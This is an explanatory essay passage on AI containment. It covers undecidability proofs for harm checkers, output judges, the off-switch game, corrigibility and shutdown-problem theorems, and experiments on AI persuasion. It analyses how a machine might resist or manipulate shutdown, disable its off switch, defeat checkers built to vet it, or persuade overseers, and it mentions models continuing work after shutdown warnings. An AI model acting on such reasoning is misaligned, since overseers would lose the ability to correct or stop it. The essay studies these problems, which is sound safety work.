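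A faster computer or a cleverer AI would not help, because the same trick works against any predictor that is itself a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this covers every machine people could build, since known physics gives no way to compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory. If so, even a superintelligence could not be an infallible predictor. But the proof doesn't rule out settling any particular case. For example, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the program above never stops.

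In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose the property is printing a certain password. To test whether a program T stops, one could write a second program that runs T silently and then prints the password. The second program prints the password only if T stops, so an infallible password detector would also solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which are easy to check.

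### The proof that no checker can detect all harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R, receives the state of the world as its input D, and acts on the world according to the output, R(D). They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their argument uses three functions:

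- `Harm(R, D)` answers "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" if it would not.
- `Control(R, D)` consults `Harm`. It blocks the run if the answer is "true" and allows it if the answer is "false".
- `HaltHarm(T, I)` runs a program T on an input I and then, if T stops, carries out an operation that harms humans.

The proof assumes that `Harm` works and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that `Harm` always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
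2. Choose any program T and any input I. Running T harms nobody, because T is an isolated calculation with no connection to the outside world.
3. `HaltHarm(T, I)` therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful operation.
4. Ask `Harm` about `HaltHarm` with the input (T, I). It must answer "true" if T stops and "false" if T runs forever.
5. `Harm` would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So there is no such function as `Harm`, and `Control` cannot work without it.

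If T is the Goldbach program, `Harm` would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether `HaltHarm` is dangerous. The proof only requires `HaltHarm` to be one of the programs that `Harm` must evaluate, so nobody needs to run `HaltHarm`.

The theorem covers all programs, most of which are nothing like a superintelligence. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

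This last step is weaker than the theorem, because being able to run any program doesn't make a machine's conduct unpredictable. A machine could run the Goldbach program for a mathematician and print the result without being set up to hurt anyone if the program stopped. The difficulty arises for a particular machine only if its harmfulness depends on calculations whose outcome nobody can predict.

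### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly sort every program and input into harmful and harmless and always finish. It leaves open whether a particular machine can be shown to be safe, and whether people can switch off a machine that is already running. `Control` decides before the run begins, but a person who cuts the power halfway through does not need to have predicted anything.

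The paper's title suggests more than this because the paper defines containment in an unusual way. A machine sealed in a vault forever would be contained in the ordinary sense, but not in the paper's sense, which also requires the control strategy to let every harmless run go ahead. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further still.

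If people are willing to block some harmless programs as well, they can have a checker that never approves a harmful one. Pérez-Acle points to the verifier that guards the core of some operating systems, which admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. Such a checker will always reject some safe programs. For example, someone could write a program that does something forbidden if the checker certifies it and otherwise does nothing. The checker has to reject this program to avoid approving a harmful one, even though the program is safe once rejected.

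Pérez-Acle also shows that harm is easier to confirm than safety. If a program will do something forbidden, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can establish that a program never will. Running the program to find out is little help if the forbidden act is irreversible, unless people can run it in a simulation.

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate checks, whose error rate could at best be arbitrarily small but not zero. How reassuring that is depends on which programs people use to measure the errors. Pérez-Acle tried a crude safety test on 2.2 million random programs, running each for a fixed number of steps and approving it if it had done nothing forbidden by then. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps approved 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A test of 64 steps approved only two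 unsafe programs in the whole sample, and a test of 128 steps approved none.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Each program ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers. Seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half of its allotted time. The eighth was always right, because it ran the program for the full time. A low error rate on ordinary software is therefore weak evidence of how a checker would perform on software written to pass it, and a superintelligence with something to hide would be extremely good at writing such software.

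The eighth checker succeeded because there was a time limit. Real computers have finite memory, and people can limit how long a program runs, so a checker can always determine whether the program does something forbidden within that time. But Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is right about every program cannot be much faster than running the program. Checking thirty years of a machine's operation this way could take about thirty years and require a simulated world good enough to show the harm.

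| Kind of check | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only what the checker can prove safe | No approved program breaks the rule | Some safe programs are rejected |
| Run the program in isolation for its full allotted time | A correct answer for that period | As much time as the program itself takes |
| Run a short test | Speed, and few errors on ordinary programs | Failure against programs designed to pass |
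| Intercept forbidden actions during the run | No prediction needed | Protection only against actions the monitor recognises |

### The reply from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply the month after the paper came out. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes AI safety impossible. Engineers study particular programs and do not have to judge arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

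CSER's main evidence is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. They have verified an operating system this way, for example, and programmers can make verification easier by writing their code with it in mind. CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence might run any program at all, arguing that people could build one that runs only certain programs. It argues that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that a machine that ran arbitrary programs might not deserve to be called superintelligent.

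Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and would have to take the state of the world as its input. In their view, the restrictions that make verification possible would make the machine useless for those purposes.

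CSER is right that a theorem about all programs does not show that a particular program cannot be verified, however general its abilities. Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that superintelligent machines would be written in languages that can express any computation, but most ordinary software is too, including software that engineers have verified.

The paper's point about the open world is much stronger. Engineers can specify what an operating system should do when a program requests memory. To prove that a machine will not harm humanity, they would need an equally exact definition of harm and a model of how the world responds to the machine's actions. Both would be just as hard to write for a machine that always stopped within a second, so this difficulty has little to do with the halting problem. The proof leaves the difficulty out because it represents harm as a single operation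 in a programming language.

CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Its examples of successful verification are far simpler than a superintelligence, so they show that the theorem doesn't prevent verification, but not that engineers could verify a superintelligence. Developers also aren't keeping to the restriction CSER suggests, since many AI agents now write and run programs as part of their work.

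### Machines built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) took up the suggestion that people should build machines they can check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they propose using only designs that always finish. An ordinary neural network already does, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces an output. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and in principle someone could try them all. For 300 bits, there are more possible values than atoms in the observable universe, so the question can be answered in theory but not in practice.

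Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. They assume a "judge function", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside produces.

The guarantee can fail when someone turns the network into an agent by running it in a loop, where each output leads to another step. The loop might never end even though each step does, and a judge that approves each step separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or some other mechanism that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, which they compare to mortality. They say this would let people check alignment in principle but wouldn't make the system aligned with human values,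 and someone would still have to write the judge function.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that checking one fixed, finite machine is not enough. A machine that rewrites itself may become a different machine, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This is an important worry if a superintelligence improves itself in the way Good expected. But the conclusion goes too far, for the reason CSER gave in 2021. The result rules out a procedure that works for every possible change, but people could still require a proof that each particular change is safe and refuse any change without one.

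Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a similar recommendation. No fixed verifier can certify every compliant system once systems become complex enough, so Hasan favours requiring each system to come with its own proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. This partly addresses the problem with Good's docile machine, which is that people would have to take its advice about how to control it largely on trust. They could instead ask for a proof and check it with a simple program of their own. The proof would still cover only what was in the specification, and a machine that understood the specification better than the people who wrote it might satisfy it in a way they would hate.

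Fox disputes a different claim in the 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived because Rice's theorem makes intelligence undecidable too. Fox objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs for each input, whereas intelligence also seems to depend on speed. Few people would have been impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. Fox makes a similar objection about containment, since a machine could leak a secret through its memory without including it in an output. These objections leave open whether a program could decide either question. The theorem about harm still holds, because the `HaltHarm` argument proves it without using Rice's theorem.

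### Checking a recommendation

A recommendation fits this framework badly. Suppose that an oracle prints "Have no more children" and stops. We know that the program halts and what it outputs, but whether harm follows depends on what people do next, so `Harm` would have to predict how billions of people would respond over several decades. Alfonseca and colleagues formally include the state of the world in the input, but their proof needs an operation that harms people whenever the program reaches it, and printing a sentence does that only if people can be relied on to obey.

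Publishing the checker's verdict might also change the result. If the verdict were that the advice is harmless because hardly anyone would follow it, some people might take this as an endorsement and follow the advice. The prediction would then be wrong, much as it is for the program that receives a verdict and does the opposite. But people will not necessarily behave like that program, so this is a practical difficulty and not a proof that prediction is impossible.

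In Metzinger's case, the outcome is easy to predict. If everyone followed the advice, humanity would die out in about a century. People disagree about whether this would be a harm, and a checker can only apply its designers' answer. They could program a judge function to block any advice to end reproduction, but this would put Gloor's axiom into software and carry the same risk of protecting a moral mistake. The function would also miss a tax or housing policy that made children unaffordable without mentioning them. Foreseeing the effects of such a policy is hard, but governments already face this kind of forecasting problem with advice from human experts.

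People can also reject a recommendation without knowing whether it is harmful. Unlike `Control`, which must let every harmless program run, a parliament can turn down harmless policies. It can therefore reject any advice whose consequences it does not understand, though it will lose some good advice as a result.

Pérez-Acle's advice to people who write rules is useful when the machine is an agent. Compliance with a rule such as "never cause harm" can't be certified in general, because no finite record can show that a program will never break the rule. A rule that something must happen before the program acts is easier to certify, because a record of the event is enough to show compliance. People could therefore require an agent to submit its plan for approval before its first action, and check that it had done so without predicting anything else about it. They would still have to understand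 the plan well enough to know whether to reject it.

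## Decision theory: when a machine would let people refuse or switch it off

Requiring an agent to submit its plan for approval gives people a veto only if the agent waits for their answer. Engineers can make a weak agent wait by withholding the access it needs to carry out the plan. A superintelligence might get around that barrier, so people would be safer if it had no reason to try. Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, can help work out when a machine would have such a reason.

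### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. A robot told to fetch coffee has to stay on to do it. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on helps with almost any goal, which is why philosophers call self-preservation instrumentally convergent. This applies even to Metzinger's machine, which has no attachment to its own existence but could not end human births if people switched it off first.

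*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses a mathematical version of this argument by Turner and colleagues. They treat shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave, so choosing it means giving up every other option. Suppose a machine can either settle permanently in one of 99 rooms or turn itself off. If its goals are random, so that each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will turn itself off only one time in a hundred. Thorstad replies that a machine that avoids shutdown is still a long way from disempowering humanity, because it would have to believe that doing so was necessary for staying on.

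Developers also don't pick a machine's goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered goals that fit everything an agent met in training. They argued that in a situation unlike its training, any such goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to treating these goals as equally likely, because AI models, like people, carry lessons over to new cases. Somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it leaves open how well the lessons would carry over to a machine far more capable than its predecessors.

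Thorstad also points out that a machine's reason to stay switched on may not be decisive. The machine could care about people's wishes as well as about coffee, and a catastrophe for humanity would ruin most goals it might have. This is somewhat reassuring about machines in general, but not about one that has concluded that humanity should end.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would want people to be able to stop it. Their machine has a plan that would be worth some amount U to a person. U is negative if the plan would do harm. The machine's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what U is. It can do one of three things:

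- It can act at once, bypassing the person. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that the person knows U and is perfectly rational, and so allows the plan only if U is not negative. Proposing then gives U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which can be written as max(U, 0). Its expected value, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be lower than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. The machine therefore never expects to do worse by proposing than by acting or switching off, and it expects to do better than either if it thinks that the plan could be good or bad.

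For example, suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Proposing the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks it whenever it is bad. Switching itself off is worth 0, so the machine does best by proposing the plan.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about the plan. If the switch went off at random, waiting for it would never beat the better of the other two choices. People who make mistakes fall between these two cases. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, proposing is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This is more than 0 as long as e is below about 43%, so an uncertain machine has reason to consult even a rather unreliable person.

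A confident machine defers much less readily. If the good outcome has probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and proposing is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the machine defers only if e is below about 0.095.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of proposing | The machine proposes if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% of the time |
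| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |

Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it. A superintelligence might likewise see adults as unable to judge its actions.

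### A machine that thinks people are biased

A machine's reason to defer to people depends on what kind of mistakes they make, as well as how often they make them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who mostly errs when little is at stake. The person allows a plan worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 5, the person would wrongly allow a plan worth −2 about 40% of the time, but a plan worth −20 only about 2% of the time. A machine that modelled people this way would have most reason to consult them when the stakes are highest.

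Existence bias would have the opposite effect. It would often lead people to reject a plan to end humanity even when the plan was good. Suppose that they always reject a bad plan and reject a good one 95% of the time. If the machine is 95% sure that its plan is good, proposing it is worth 9.5 × 0.05, or about 0.5, while acting without asking is worth 8.5. Even a machine that was trying to do what was best for people would therefore have little reason to accept their refusal if it believed in existence bias, because it would have expected them to refuse whether or not the plan was good.

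The same calculation could lead the machine to let people refuse, because U should include everything that matters to them. If forcing the plan on people would itself do more than about 8 units of harm, the machine would do better to propose it and accept the probable refusal. But the machine would have to estimate that harm, and it might attribute part of people's wish to decide for themselves to the same bias. The result is sensitive to such judgements. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the machine's choice depends on five statistics that summarise them.

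People's behaviour may not correct a machine that is mistaken about them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses machines that infer goals from people's actions. If a person's best action is the same under two goals, a machine that sees the person take it cannot be sure which goal the person has. For example, if a machine advised people to stop having children, they would refuse if the advice were wrong, but also if it were right and they were too biased to see that.

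### What the game leaves out

The incentive to defer comes from the machine's uncertainty, so it shrinks as the machine learns. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of proposing is

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the plan's value, and c is the chance that the person will overrule the machine's best guess. With a fallible person, a smaller σ² eventually makes the result negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be useful. They also acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know from them, and then decide for itself.

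A related objection is that uncertainty makes a machine defer only on the questions it is uncertain about. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people about that but would have no reason to stop if they objected to the paperclips.

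Programmers could easily leave such a gap by accident. In an example from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54. A machine with the error prefers the risky action in either case, so it ignores an order to shut down, whatever people tell it about the action's true value. The −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, which lowers people's average payoff by 2.5. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so people lose on average whatever they do.

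The outcome is better if engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order. People can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the losses return if the machine can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could ideally verify separately, and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes. The machine would still have to have no incentive to remove the module.

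The machine may also know things that people don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine and the person it is helping each have private information, and the machine may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, it might have seen data showing that a suspicious-looking plan is safe, and expect anyone without that data to reject the plan. Giving either of them more information can make the machine defer less, so sharing information is not a reliable remedy. A superintelligence would have far more private information than any adviser today.

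In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a small chance of error can remove a machine's reason to let a person refuse. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her.

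Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, since free information never lowers the expected value of a rational agent's decision, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. But deferring to Alice means doing what she says, and Rob could hear her answer and book the hotel anyway. Neth adds that a real machine might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. The theorem can fail for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or for one that is not certain it will revise its beliefs correctly.

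The most serious problem for the original proposal is that the machine's deference depends on the beliefs it starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped designers would not have to specify human preferences exactly, but designers would instead have to specify the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. The game still gives a reason to make machines uncertain about their goals, since a machine that was certain of its goal would have no use for advice on it, but this uncertainty cannot guarantee that the machine will accept a refusal. It is also unclear whether the theory describes real systems, because nothing in the design of a language model obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value.

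### Building in acceptance of shutdown

People could instead try to build a machine that accepts shutdown whether or not it agrees with their reasons. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and ensure that people can still shut it down after it modifies itself or builds other machines.

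Shutdown is the simplest test case. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 10 units of its normal goal if it keeps working, and its makers promise it a reward for shutting down when they press a button. A reward of 5 units gives the machine a reason to stop them from pressing the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the required reward changes whenever the machine expects to achieve more or less by working.

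*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates an AI "child" that earns rewards for itself and for caring for its supervisor, the "mother". When the child could switch the mother off to avoid her interruptions, it did so if the reward for care was below about 82% of its own reward. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow with whatever else the machine stood to gain.

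Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, suggested a way to make a machine value being shut down and being left running equally. If people press the shutdown button, the machine receives as much value as it would have expected to achieve had they not pressed it. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine shuts down when told to and will give up nothing to make the button more or less likely to be pressed. Until the button is pressed, the machine behaves exactly as if it were sure that nobody would press it.

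The compensation rule causes two problems. If the machine is writing software to run heavy construction equipment, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the equipment stop when people press the button, so it might shut down and leave the equipment running. It also has an incentive to have the button pressed after bad outcomes. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the machine would expect 10 in that case, and the compensation rule would give it 10 after tails as well. A more powerful machine could gamble recklessly in the same way, arranging its own shutdown in every case but the best.

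Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The machine would still have a reason to look for ways to interfere that the penalties did not cover. The researchers thought it unwise to build a machine that searches for ways to defeat its makers, even if the makers expect it to fail. They found no design that met all their requirements.

### Why useful machines care about the button

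Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked whether the difficulty was limited to those designs. He wants an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, most of which sound harmless. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

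The first theorem implies that such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between these outcomes.

The second theorem shows that a useful agent would rarely lack a preference about whether someone presses the button. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either, which makes 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must therefore prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. For each short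 life, the agent can be indifferent to at most one long life, so it has no preference in at most six of the 36 pairs and cares whether someone presses the button in the other 30 or more.

The third theorem covers cases where interfering with a button takes time and resources. Even then, an agent that is willing to give something up now for a larger gain later will sometimes give something up now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal side of stopping AI agents, notes that the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

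Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A machine could prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once people ask it to, either because it respects their wishes or because it treats an urgent request as evidence of danger. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when told to. Thornley doubts that training can make a machine averse enough to interfering with the shutdown button in every situation. Thorstad replies that a machine can be imperfectly aligned without being so indifferent to people that it causes a catastrophe after they have begged it to stop.

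The objection is strongest for machines that take people's requests seriously. Many present models do, though in tests some have kept working after a shutdown warning. The objection is weaker for a machine like Metzinger's, which can already explain why people would beg it to stop. Such a machine would learn nothing from the request, so it would stop only if it respected people's wishes for their own sake.

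### Machines with gaps in their preferences

The second theorem assumes that, given any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People often do neither. Someone might be unable to choose between careers in music and law, and still be unable to choose if the law career paid an extra £100 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra £100 would have made the person prefer law. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

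In a later paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training machines to have a gap between any two lives of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in a life of a given length, but it would have no preference between a short life with no facts and a long life with five, so it would have nothing to gain by spending resources to delay shutdown. Developers would give the agent less reward whenever it kept choosing lives of the same length, so that it learned to choose between lengths at random.

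Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on agents that collect coins in a simple grid. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they had chosen. But Thorstad argues that the method has a drawback that this measure of success doesn't capture. In one of his examples, an agent can reach more coins by pressing a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while an agent trained with the method presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game would offer. He compares this with a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying would help keep him out of jail.

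Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and doubts that the danger is well enough established to justify it. The loss would be worth accepting for a machine that might act on a plan to end humanity. It would be harder to justify for one that books hotels, and a developer competing with others would be tempted to skip the training.

Another criticism is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, or that it could harm itself. It might swap A for B, because it has no preference between them, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agents follow plans that are worse than others available to them. Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they don't have to. An agent could, for instance, remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. But such a rule might gradually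 fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, until it acted as if it could compare everything. Petersen calls this "trammelling". Commenters also discuss it in response to *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, where one questions whether an AI would have a concept that matches what people mean by a shutdown button.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon treat shutdown as a special case of a game in which the machine tries to satisfy preferences it is unsure of. They argue that to make evading shutdown unacceptable, the penalty for it must be infinitely larger than any benefit from the machine's tasks. A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, and a machine convinced that it could prevent all future suffering would assign that outcome a very large benefit. An infinite penalty prevents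 this, but it could make the machine useless. Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine that protected its shutdown button above all else might spend its resources repeatedly checking that the button still worked.

Even a machine that met Thornley's three requirements could try to get its recommendation accepted. Persuading people to stop having children would further its goal however long it expected to run, so having no preference about its own lifespan would not stop it from trying. The off-switch game has a similar gap, because it assumes that proposing a plan doesn't change people's preferences. Neth points out that a machine might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. It could then wait for permission every time and almost always get it.

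## Persuasion experiments: whether AI can change people's minds

A machine that always waits for permission can still argue its case, and people will not ignore or veto a recommendation they have come to agree with. Whether they would refuse therefore depends partly on how well an AI can change their minds. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly with political questions. In typed conversations, AI models are now more persuasive than the most skilled human persuaders the researchers could recruit. The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade people to give up having children.

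### Models against champion debaters

The toughest comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them to agree, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell people which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

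The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. No group of human persuaders did as well:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
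| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

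The 13-point rise is in average agreement, not in the share of people who changed sides, which Hackenburg and colleagues counted separately. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

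Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers offered people another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

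AI's lead over human persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two across earlier studies and found widely varying results. On average, they were about equally persuasive, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

### What makes a model persuasive

The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to type. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the limits changed several things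 at once, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar result in a larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues. Models told to argue from facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing a proposal to fit the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

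Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the most promising one. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A leading developer therefore cannot stop others from building persuasive AI by refusing to build it.

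A model's size made less difference to its persuasiveness than its training did. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

A smaller experiment no longer shows that personal information makes GPT-4 more persuasive, although it first seemed to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. With those details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing people closer to its side. Without them, its advantage could have been due to chance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta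 Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed an error in the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the details, and the corrected difference could also be due to chance.

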